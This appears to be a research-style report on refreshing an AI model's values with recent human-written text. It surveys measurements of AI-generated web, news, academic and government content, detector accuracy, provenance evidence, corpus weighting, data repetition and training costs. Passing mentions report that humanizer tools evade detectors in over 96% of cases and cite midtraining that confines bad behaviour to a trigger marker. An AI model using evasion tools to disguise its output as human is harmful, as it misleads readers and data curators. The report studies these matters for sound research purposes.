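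In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) made the most careful estimate of how many web pages contain text that a language model generated or edited. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that developers use for pretraining, in snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026. They ran two detectors on the pages and corrected for the detectors' errors, using pages from before 2022 to estimate false alarms and labeled texts to estimate misses. About 24% of pages in August 2026 contained such text. The share was 32.8% for English-only pages and around 6% on .gov and .edu sites.

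*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), put the figure for English pages at only 10% in July 2026. Differences in method probably explain much of the gap. Pew counted only pages with significant signs of AI authorship and did not correct for AI text its detector missed. Both studies used the same free detector, which caught only 72% of fully machine-written English text in one of Visokay and colleagues' benchmarks. Both figures also include pages that have been online for years. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, Pew's share was over a third.

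The machine-written share is higher still among new articles. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* covers 55,400 English articles and lists published from January 2020 to March 2026. Since early 2025, about half of the new ones have been mainly machine-written. The estimate averages the results of three detectors, each with false-positive and average miss rates below 2% in Graphite's own tests. Companies use this kind of article to attract search traffic, so the figure is weak evidence about what people write for other reasons.

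Newspapers contain much less machine-written text. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran the commercial detector Pangram on 186,507 articles from the summer of 2025. It flagged 9.1% as partly or fully machine-written, but only 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000. These figures are more than a year old, and both percentages have probably risen.

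Academic writing calls for a different method, because researchers mostly use models to edit. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, looked for words that models overuse. If a share *q* of papers contains such a word, and the trend before 2023 predicts a share *p*, then the share of papers with help from a model is at least

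$$\hat\beta=\frac{q-p}{1-p}$$

In December 2025, 50% of biomedical abstracts contained the word "these", when the earlier trend predicted 33%, which implies that models helped with at least 25% of abstracts. An estimate based on many words at once put the share at 89% for full papers, with a standard error of 3 points. The method assumes that people's own vocabulary would have followed its earlier trend, and it counts a paper if a model helped with any part of it. In random 255-word passages, the share was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) uses a similar analysis and estimates 54% for 2025 and 87% for the first half of 2026, with a margin of 8 to 10 points.

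Estimates for reviews are the least certain. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) uses labels from Pangram's developer that mark 21% of 75,800 peer reviews for a 2026 machine-learning conference as machine-written. *Sem-Detect* (2026) reports that, on a sample from the same conference, this developer's detector classed 24% of reviews as fully machine-written, while a rival detector classed only 5% that way and far more as human reviews polished by a model. For consumer reviews, Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, analyzed 13.8 million from Trustpilot and concluded that they could not estimate how many were machine-written in total. They found that ratings in unverified reviews fell slightly after OpenAI released new models or cut prices, which suggests that some businesses were using the models to attack competitors.

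Even official records published since 2022 can't be assumed to be human-written. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, trained a classifier on older parliamentary documents and machine-written versions of them. In newer written statements to the UK Parliament and newer Swedish motions, it detected a steady rise in undisclosed use of language models from 2022 onward. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, estimated that models wrote about 5% of the text in a sample of US government publications and 7% in a Chinese one, up from almost nothing in 2021. The samples were small, and the true US figure could be between 1% and 11%.

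### What is left after filtering

Detectors now recognize plain machine-written text very well. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on about 36,000 documents from 24 datasets. Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts and flagged none of the 9,687 English texts known to be human-written. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did just as well with a simple prompt and no special training.

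Other detectors can be far less accurate. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that an open-source detector misclassified up to 78% of human text in some genres. Error rates also depend on which verdicts count as AI use. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false-positive rates for two commercial detectors on essays from before ChatGPT, but much higher rates when "mixed" verdicts were included.

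Detectors often miss a model's involvement when someone disguises the text or the model only edits it. Epoch AI, a research group, had models imitate the style of particular authors, and three detectors missed 10% to 18% of the results. For scientific writing, they missed about a quarter. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026), a model refined published abstracts. Pangram missed 20% to 36% of the refined versions, and GPTZero missed 52% to 62%. After a "humanizer", a tool that rewrites text to evade detection, was applied, both missed more than 96%.

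What these rates mean for a corpus depends on how much machine-written text it contains to begin with. If *p* is the machine-written share of the pool, *m* the share of it that the detector misses and *f* the share of human text it wrongly rejects, the machine-written share of the text it keeps is

$$r=\frac{p\,m}{p\,m+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

If 40 of 100 documents are machine-written, a detector that misses 5% of machine text and rejects 1% of human text keeps 2 machine-written documents and 59.4 human ones. About 3.3% of the documents it keeps are machine-written. The other rows below use measured rates.

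| Pool and kind of machine text | Machine-written before | Missed | Human text rejected | Machine-written after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 40% | 5% | 1% | 3.3% |
| New English articles, plain | 50% | 3% | 0% | 2.9% |
| New English articles, imitating an author | 50% | 10% | 0% | 9% |
| English web pages, free detector | 32.8% | 28% | 4.5% | 12.5% |
| Biomedical abstracts, lightly edited | 68% | 20% | 0% | 30% |
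| New English articles, humanized | 50% | 97% | 0% | 49% |

Most rows take the share of machine text from one study and the error rates from another, and each assumes that all the machine text in the pool is of one kind, whereas a real pool would contain a mixture. Still, filtering works well on text that nobody has tried to disguise, but it does almost nothing against humanizers. A corpus is therefore safer when its writers have no reason to hide their use of a model.

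Running a second detector helps less if it tends to miss the same texts as the first. On one benchmark in Visokay and colleagues' study, the free detector missed 28% of machine-written texts, and Pangram 4, from the same developer, missed 36% of those. Together they would miss about 10%, compared with less than 4% if their errors were unrelated.

Cost is not a serious obstacle for a small corpus. At the prices that Desai and colleagues give, checking a billion tokens, or about a million documents of average length, would cost around $376,000 with Pangram and $27,000 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. In Landymore's *ChatGPT Has Already Polluted the Internet*, the Cambridge researcher Maurice Chiodo predicts that cleaning the data would be "prohibitively expensive, probably impossible". He is closer to the truth about impossibility than about expense, at least for humanized text, which is AI text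 altered to evade detectors.

The table's row on abstracts raises the question of what a developer is trying to remove. If someone drafts an article in imperfect English and asks a chatbot to correct it, the article still expresses that person's opinion, unless the edit softened it. The reverse case, in which a person writes out a chatbot's argument in their own words, is worse for a refresh, because a detector that looks only at the prose would correctly label the text human.

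Desai and colleagues tested whether language models can recognize when a story written by a person is based on a model's ideas. In a small sample, Claude Fable 5.2 recognized this in 98% of cases, compared with 30% to 80% for the other leading closed models. It is unclear whether this works for opinions, since either a person or a model could come up with a familiar argument about taxes.

### Evidence beyond style

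Even a perfect detector would not verify text as human in the sense a refresh requires, because it uses only the text itself. Other methods use evidence of where the text came from.

A signed provenance record is a cryptographic signature attached to a file that can show which device or account produced it, when, and whether anyone has altered it since. But a person can still copy out a chatbot's answer on a signed device. A saved revision history is better evidence of human writing because it shows how the draft developed, including false starts and deletions. Karr and colleagues recommend that universities look at drafts and revision histories before accusing a student, and a developer could ask writers for the same records. Watermarks instead mark machine-written text as the model produces it. The model's developer has to add them, so text without a watermark may still be machine-written.

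Proof of a transaction is weaker evidence that a person wrote the text. Trustpilot marks a review as verified when it is linked to a confirmed purchase or experience. Lerman and colleagues used verified reviews as their control group because they are more likely to come from real customers, but those customers may still have asked a chatbot for the wording.

A publisher can also vouch that its writers' work is human-written, but few newspapers do so publicly. In a sample of 200 newspapers, Russell and colleagues found two with a published ban on AI-written content, 12 that allowed it under stated rules and 186 with no public policy. Of 200 articles flagged for AI use, only seven disclosed it. A publisher's assurance is worth little unless it is enforced, and enforcement is hardest for outside contributors. At the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, Pangram flagged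 4.5% of opinion pieces but 0.7% of news articles. Unfortunately, opinion pieces contain more value-bearing text than any other part of a newspaper.

Supervised writing gives stronger evidence of human authorship, because researchers can watch people write or block other software while they do. The AITDNA dataset, which Visokay and colleagues used to compare detectors, has 353 English essays and scientific texts from recruited authors, 95 of them written without AI. But writers have to be paid. If a writer produces 500 words an hour for $20, a million tokens would cost about $30,000, not counting supervision.

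Unscripted speech is the best large-scale evidence of human authorship, because someone answering a question in a live conversation has little time to consult a chatbot. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, collected 1,326 episodes of conversational podcasts and listened to a sample episode of each candidate show to check that the talk was spontaneous. Parliamentary debates are less reliable because, as Suvanto and colleagues point out, members often read from scripts that a model may have written. Replies to interruptions are safer than opening speeches. Where a podcast had no transcript, Anderson and colleagues made one with OpenAI's Whisper. A transcription model can get words wrong, but it is unlikely to add arguments.

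### How much text these sources could yield

Nobody appears to have counted the yearly output of such sources, so the estimates below are partly based on assumptions. All of them use an assumed ratio of three quarters of a word per token.

| Source | Basis | Tokens a year |
|---|---|---|
| Debates in one English-speaking parliament | 1,000 hours at 150 words a minute (assumed) | 12 million |
| US appellate court opinions | 30,000 opinions of 3,000 words (assumed) | 120 million |
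| Larger American newspapers | A fifth of Russell and colleagues' three-month sample, scaled to a year | 115 million |
| Opinion pieces in three national newspapers | 44,803 pieces in about 38 months | 15 million |
| 1,000 weekly podcasts | About 16,600 words an episode, from Anderson and colleagues | 1.2 billion |

The newspaper figure depends heavily on what counts as an enforced rule. It covers papers with a circulation above about 50,000, assuming that large papers enforce rules on their staff. If only papers with a published ban qualified, and they made up 1% of output, as they did of the sample, they would yield around 6 million tokens.

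Parliaments could supply more text to a developer who wants several languages. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) describes a collection of official speech records from 33 parliaments, covering 2023 to April 2026. If each parliament produced 12 million tokens a year, together they would produce about 400 million.

The UK Parliament publishes Hansard, its official record, under an open license, and American court opinions are largely free of copyright. If the other parliaments' terms are similar, five English-speaking parliaments and the American appellate courts would together supply about 180 million tokens a year with few legal problems. But court opinions are mostly about procedure and precedent, and law clerks with access to chatbots help write them.

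The most opinionated sources are the hardest to license. Newspaper owners have sued AI companies for training on their articles, and Russell and colleagues released links instead of full texts. Anderson and colleagues could share only snippets of their transcripts. A developer would have to negotiate with each podcast or publisher, though 1,000 podcasts would be manageable. Biomedical papers are easier to license, since many allow commercial use, but most now show signs of language model use.

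### Whose values the text would contain

Almost everyone in these sources talks or writes for a living. Members of parliament, judges, columnists and podcast hosts are richer and better educated than the public, and they follow politics much more closely. Training a model on their recent words might update it to the current opinions of officials and journalists, which could differ from the public's by more than public opinion has changed since 2022.

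Filtering out machine-written text can make a corpus less representative. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that in 2025 language models helped with 37% of biomedical papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72% of those from elsewhere, so a rule against any machine editing would remove a much larger share of the papers from other countries. Karr and colleagues report that the detector Pangram flagged 2% of chemistry abstracts from 2023 to 2025 as machine-written, but 24% in political science and 27% in theology. Most of those flags are probably correct, since Pangram flagged none of the abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but the filter would still remove a larger share of text from the subjects richest in moral and political argument.

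One remedy is to weight the text as pollsters weight their respondents. Visokay and colleagues did this for web pages, giving each kind of page its true share of the web. For a corpus, each group of writers would get the weight

$$w_g=\frac{P_g}{C_g}$$

where *P* is the group's share of the population and *C* its share of the corpus. Suppose graduates wrote 80 of 100 documents but make up 40% of the public, and that 70% of graduates and 50% of other people support some policy. Unweighted, the corpus shows 66% support. Graduates' documents should get a weight of 0.5 and the others a weight of 3, which brings support down to the correct 58%.

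Weighting uses up text. The effective size of a weighted sample is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

which is 50 in this example, so half the value of the corpus has gone. In training, a weight of 3 also means showing the model the same 20 documents more often or with larger updates, and repetition encourages copying.

Weighting also corrects only for traits that someone recorded. Giving more weight to a columnist without a degree, for example, won't make their views those of a typical voter. Parliamentary records do include party labels, so a developer could weight speeches by each party's current support. That would correct the balance between parties but not the difference between a party's members of parliament and its voters.

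Alternatively, the developer could weight documents by the opinions in them until the corpus matches a recent survey. This guarantees the right balance on the survey's questions, but it is nearly circular, because the answers then come from the survey and only the reasons come from the text. A fair test would be to weight the corpus using half the questions and measure the refreshed model on the other half. If the model's answers to the second half also moved toward the public's, the text would have contributed information about public opinion beyond the survey answers used for the weighting.

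Paying a representative panel to write would deal with the problem more directly. At the rate assumed earlier, 10 million tokens would cost about $300,000. People may write more carefully for a researcher than for their friends, as they do when answering a pollster, but the opinions would come from the right mix of people.

### When people pick up language from models

People who write without a chatbot can still use words they picked up from one. Anderson and colleagues looked for signs of this in speech, where direct copying is unlikely. They compared equal numbers of podcast episodes from before and after 2022, with about 11 million words from each period, and counted 20 words that models are known to overuse. On average, these words became about 23% more frequent, while a comparison set of synonyms rose by about 3%, which was not statistically significant. "Surpass" rose from 1.5 to 3.5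 uses per million words, but "realm" and "crucial" became less common.

The evidence is suggestive but thin. Only five of the 20 words rose significantly on their own, and the researchers acknowledge that ordinary language change could be responsible. One of the five is "align", which people on technology podcasts may use more now that they discuss AI alignment. The mix of speakers also changed. The researchers matched the number of episodes, but episodes of the *Lex Fridman* podcast became longer, and its share of the words rose from about 21% to 31%.

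Vocabulary that people pick up from language models matters little for updating a model's values, because using a word like "delve" doesn't commit anyone to a view on immigration. It would matter more if models changed people's opinions, since verified human text would then contain some of the attitudes that verification was meant to keep out. Atkinson and O'Bryan cite an experiment in which exposure to language models shifted people's policy preferences.

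Opinions influenced by chatbots arguably still belong to the people who hold them. Newspapers, teachers and churches have always influenced opinion, and pollsters don't discard an answer because the respondent got it from the radio. A refresh of a model's values aims to reflect what the public thinks now, and the surveys used to judge it also include any influence from chatbots. Accepting a chatbot's argument after weighing it is also different from posting its output unread.

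This reply does not remove the risk of a loop in which models influence people and then learn from them, but the effect should weaken as it passes through people. Suppose a chatbot leans 10 points further toward a policy than the public does, and its use moves public opinion by 1 point. Updating a model on human text would pass on that 1 point, while training it on the chatbot's own output could pass on all 10. Successive chatbots with the same leaning could still move opinion further each time.

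A developer could measure part of this by training separate copies of a model on writing by chatbot users and non-users, then comparing the results. Bestvater and colleagues report that around half of US adults use chatbots, so a paid panel could include both groups and record who belongs to each. The groups would have to match in age, education and politics, or the results would mostly reflect those differences rather than chatbot use.

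## How much data and compute a refresh would need

Earlier experiments show how much text was enough to update a model's values in particular cases, which gives a rough estimate for a refresh. None has searched for the smallest corpus that would work. The compute needed is much easier to estimate, because it depends mainly on model size and the number of tokens.

### From purpose-written documents to ordinary text

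Brazilek and Tidmarsh shifted a model's answers about animals with 5.12 million tokens of synthetic documents. Li and colleagues used 41 million in *Model Spec Midtraining*, and Tice and colleagues used 500 million. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model on 13.6 million tokens about animal welfare and the same amount of general web text. OpenAI used about 340 million tokens.

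Nearly all the text in such documents serves the intended value. In ordinary writing only a share *s* bears on contested values, so the developer needs a larger pool:

$$D_{\text{pool}}=\frac{D_{\text{value}}}{s}$$

If *s* is 1%, which is a guess, the three main experiments correspond to about 0.5, 4 and 50 billion tokens.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, measured something close to this share. They sampled English documents, excluding code and mathematics, from the training data of three families of open models. Two language models classified the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

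| Collection | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% |
| Dolmino 3 | Midtraining Olmo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% |
| The Pile | Pretraining Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% |
| Dolci SFT | Supervised fine-tuning of Olmo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% |
| Dolci DPO | Preference optimization of Olmo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% |

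In the first four collections, an average of 5.4% of documents leaned left or right. This is a better figure than 1%, but it counts documents, not tokens, and an opinionated article may spend half its length on names and background. It also leaves out moral questions that don't divide left from right, such as whether to tell a dying relative the truth. On news articles that people had labeled, the classifier missed 41% of the left-leaning ones and 25% of the right-leaning ones, and it wrongly flagged 14% of the neutral ones.

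The table below shows how the measured share affects the estimate. The last two columns assume that only half the text in a flagged document is value-bearing, which halves the share to 2.7%.

| Experiment | Value-bearing tokens (measured) | Pool at 1% (assumed) | Pool at 5.4% (measured share) | Pool at 2.7% (partly assumed) | Flagged documents in that pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | 5.12 million | 0.5 billion | 95 million | 190 million | 10 million |
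| Li and colleagues | 41 million | 4.1 billion | 760 million | 1.5 billion | 82 million |
| Tice and colleagues | 500 million | 50 billion | 9.3 billion | 19 billion | 1 billion |

A developer who trains only on the flagged documents needs to verify and train on about a twentieth of the pool, but must still collect the whole pool to find them. Parliamentary debates and opinion columns would contain a much higher share of flagged documents than the web does, so a pool made from them could be smaller.

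Ceron and colleagues also compared the political stances in each collection with those of the model trained on it. They measured the models' stances with 239 statements from European voting advice websites, grouped into eight policy areas. The stances of the collections and their models had an average correlation of 0.88. This is weak evidence that the data caused the models' stances, because the pretraining collections' stances correlated with one another at 0.96 on average. A model would probably match a collection it had never trained on almost as well.

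Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about 4 billion tokens, mostly from the same Olmo 3 collection. If 2.6% of those tokens are political, the assistant is trained on around 100 million political tokens after any refresh, more than the two smaller experiments used.

### Reasons the estimate could be too low or too high

Disagreement among ordinary writers can greatly increase the amount of text needed. In the simple model used earlier for mixed opinions, moving a language model's support for a policy from 50% to 54.5% takes about 24 times as much text if 55% of the text supports the policy as it does if all of it does.

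A refresh also has to cover many questions. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's documents promoted a single value. Tice and colleagues' late-stage run used about 187,000 tokens for each of the 2,671 questions its documents addressed. At that rate, covering the 1,498 questions in OpinionQA would take about 280 million value-bearing tokens. The number needed may be lower, since Tice and colleagues' models also improved on questions without matching documents.

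Li and colleagues kept their documents at 41 million tokens and varied the later fine-tuning from 1,250 to 80,000 examples, so their experiments don't show the minimum amount of document text needed. After training on the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about a fortieth as many fine-tuning examples for a similar result, but a tenth as much document text might have worked too.

The experiments also moved models much further than a refresh would. Tice and colleagues' late-stage documents cut a base model's misaligned choices from 44.7% to 0.9%. In the same simple model, making a change that large with one-sided text takes about 12 times as much text as moving from 50% to 54.5% with mixed text. The comparison is very rough because most of the one-sided text is needed for the last few percentage points. Still, it suggests that disagreement doesn't necessarily make the estimate too low.

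Experiments with human-written text also support the lower figures. The adapters that tracked Britain's mood were trained on 4 to 9 million tokens of unselected tweets. The Reddit collections that shifted RoBERTa's politics had 33 to 47 million tokens each, though training repeated them up to 20 times. These counts already include text that expresses no values, so they don't need to be scaled up to account for it.

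More text may not make the result more reliable. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested corpora of 10 million, 100 million, 300 million and 1 billion tokens, intended to confine bad behavior to prompts containing a special marker. Two models midtrained on corpora of the same size differed drastically in how well this confinement held up under reinforcement learning. The paper concludes that success depended partly on chance and that corpus size didn't determine it. Tice and colleagues also leave open whether a fixed amount of text would be enough for larger models.

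### Training on the same text several times

A developer short of verified text can reuse it. The usual rule has been that repeating text for four passes (epochs) is nearly as good as using fresh text. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, trace this rule to a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues, which found meaningful gains up to about 16 passes and none beyond 40.

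Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of reuse directly. For a model trained for *R* passes over *U* unique tokens, they found the amount of fresh text, *U*<sub>eq</sub>, that gives the same loss in one pass. The value of a repeated token is then

$$\eta=\frac{U_{\text{eq}}-U}{RU-U}$$

If four passes over 100 million tokens work as well as one pass over 340 million, then the 300 million repeated tokens have the same effect as 240 million fresh ones. Each repeated token is therefore worth 0.8 of a fresh token.

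In models of 23 to 361 million parameters, a token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five passes in short training runs and after about ten in the longest. When the corpus stayed the same size, the best number of passes fell as models grew, from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

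That is discouraging for a refresh, which uses a small corpus on a large model. But Chai and Xiong trained every model from scratch. Their formula for the half-value point is

$$R_c\approx2.7\left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{0.24}$$

where *D* is the number of training tokens and *N* the number of parameters. For 1 billion tokens and 6.9 billion parameters it gives 1.7 passes, but that is far outside the range they tested, and a finished base model doesn't have to learn English from the new corpus.

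Mixing the scarce text with plenty of other text allows much more reuse. In over 2,000 training runs, Sedova and colleagues found that the best number of passes reached 15 to 20. The number of passes is

$$r=\frac{h\,D_{\text{total}}}{D_{\text{target}}}$$

where *h* is the scarce text's share of training. With 50 million tokens of German, the best share for their 539-million-parameter model was only 1.9%, and the rest was fresh English. A refresh with 100 million verified tokens, half replay and 1 billion training tokens in total would make five passes through the verified text. Making 20 passes at a share of 1.9% would take about 105 billion training tokens, which is no longer a small update.

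Researchers disagree about which kinds of text can be repeated most in training. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, mixed four kinds of text with web pages. Mathematics did best with about five passes, while Wikipedia, code and medical text did best with fewer, and the text that was hardest to predict could be repeated least. Chai and Xiong found that performance declined faster when the repeated text was more predictable. They repeated whole corpora instead of one part of a mixture, which may explain the difference. Conversation is probably harder to predict than an encyclopedia, so the first result suggests repeating podcast transcripts less than encyclopedia text, and the second suggests repeating them more.

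Findings differ on whether corpus size affects how many times the text can usefully be repeated. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) reports that repetition worked better with larger corpora in tests of 0.2 to 2 billion tokens, but Li, Gu and colleagues found that the amount of unique text made almost no difference to the best number of passes.

Chai and Xiong got much worse results when they repeated one part of the corpus several times before moving to the next, so a developer should space out the repeats. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) finds that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, overfit more to repeated text. It suggests mixing in similar text that isn't repeated. For a refresh, the obvious choice is older journalism, but that would also train the model on older attitudes.

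Developers training a new model, rather than updating a finished one, can repeat a small corpus during pretraining. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) did this 10 to 50 times with small collections on chemistry, music and mathematics, and the models then learned those subjects better and forgot less during fine-tuning.

Four passes over the data seem a reasonable assumption, and would cut the number of unique selected tokens needed from 1 billion to 250 million. But these studies measured loss and skills, not attitudes. Copying is a particular risk, as it was for the partisan GPT-2 models.

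### Rewriting the text with a language model

Machine rewriting can multiply a corpus far more than reuse can. Yang and colleagues used a rewriting method to teach facts, and it multiplied their corpus by 350. They developed it because earlier projects that adapted models to fields such as law and medicine had used 15 to 620 billion unique tokens, at least 10,000 times as many as Yang's group had.

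Adding model-written rewrites would leave only 0.3% of the combined corpus human-written, so most of the benefit of verifying the human sources would be lost. Yang and colleagues recognize that a rewriting model may invent facts, and they reduce the risk by having it work from the source document. A changed attitude is harder to notice than an invented fact. Suppose a podcast guest says, "They should have shut that plant years ago, and everyone on my street knew it." A model might rewrite this as "Some residents had concerns about the plant's continued operation." The rewrite keeps roughly the same facts but loses the guest's anger and the demand that the plant be shut.

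A developer could compare the stances in a sample of documents before and after rewriting, and reject a rewriting model that softens them. Even then, the evidence of human authorship would apply only to the originals. The rewritten text might also carry leanings from the model that no stance classifier detects, as the mathematics answers did in the post-training experiments.

Varying how the text is presented to the model is safer, because people still wrote every word. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) studies ways to vary the same text on each training pass, an idea borrowed from diffusion models, which learn from many corrupted copies. Chai and Xiong tried splitting words into different tokens on each pass and found that it helped only when the text was repeated many times.

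### The cost of computing

The standard estimate of the computing needed to train a model is

$$C=6ND$$

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens would therefore take about 4.1 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. At an assumed speed of 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, one Nvidia H100, a processor widely used for training, would finish the run in about 29 hours.

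Tice and colleagues report about 20,000 H100-hours for each run of roughly 550 billion tokens, or 36 H100-hours per billion. For their models, which had 6.9 billion parameters, the formula's estimate is about 20% too low, a small error compared with the uncertainty about the text. The estimates below use their measured figure and assume that compute grows in proportion to model size, so a 70-billion-parameter model would need 370 H100-hours per billion tokens.

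In mid-October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, and the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026).

| Training | Tokens | 6.9 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected recent text | 1 billion | 36 hours, $100 to $130 | 370 hours, $1,000 to $1,300 |
| Replay (assumed equal amount) | 1 billion | 36 hours, $100 to $130 | 370 hours, $1,000 to $1,300 |
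| Supervised fine-tuning | 4 billion | 145 hours, $400 to $510 | 1,480 hours, $4,000 to $5,200 |
| Total | 6 billion | 220 hours, $600 to $770 | 2,200 hours, $6,100 to $7,800 |
| Unselected text at 1%, with equal replay, before fine-tuning | 100 billion | 3,600 hours, $10,000 to $13,000 | 37,000 hours, $100,000 to $130,000 |

Preference optimization adds little compute. Training on Tice and colleagues' 270,000 preference pairs would take less than a tenth as much as the supervised fine-tuning, assuming 500 tokens per answer and counting the frozen copy of the model that the method also runs.

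Selecting the documents is also cheap. Ceron and colleagues' two classifiers have 58 billion parameters between them, and running them takes only two operations per parameter for each token. Processing a pool of 19 billion tokens with both would take about 1,500 H100-hours and cost $4,100 to $5,300.

Results vary too much by chance for one run to be enough. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* also cites work in which the effects depended on the training configuration. Testing the four replay mixtures proposed earlier and a control trained on older text, with three runs of each, would take fifteen runs. These would cost $9,000 to $12,000 for the smaller model and $90,000 to $120,000 for the larger one.

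Reinforcement learning could raise these figures a great deal, because the model writes many long answers as it trains. Post-training the largest Olmo 3 model took nine days on at most 1,024 processors, which is at most 221,000 processor-hours, or $600,000 to $780,000 at H100 prices. At that limit, fifteen repetitions would cost $9 million to $12 million. Most developers would therefore test on small models with light post-training, or add back the weight changes from the old assistant's post-training, which takes almost no computing.

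### Which input is scarcest

The main constraint is getting verified text. At the detector prices given earlier, running even the cheaper check on 1 billion selected tokens would cost more than three times as much as refreshing and fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on the same text. The check would also provide only stylistic evidence of whether people wrote the text.

The supply of text that bears on values is limited. The parliaments, courts, newspapers and podcasts considered earlier might produce 1.5 billion tokens a year. If the share that bears on values were as low as 2.7%, one year's output would match the 41 million tokens in Li and colleagues' experiment, but it would take more than 12 years to reach Tice and colleagues' 500 million. With denser sources or several passes over the same text, the four years since ChatGPT's release could be enough, though most of the text would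 come from podcasts that the developer would have to license.

Repeating post-training is the largest computing expense, and it could become the main constraint for a developer whose assistant depends on long reinforcement learning. But a developer can buy more compute more easily than it can obtain four years of representative, verifiably human opinion. Paying people to write 5 million tokens under supervision would cost about $150,000 at the rate assumed earlier, and 500 million tokens would cost $15 million. Finding out how little ordinary text is enough would therefore save far more than improving training efficiency.
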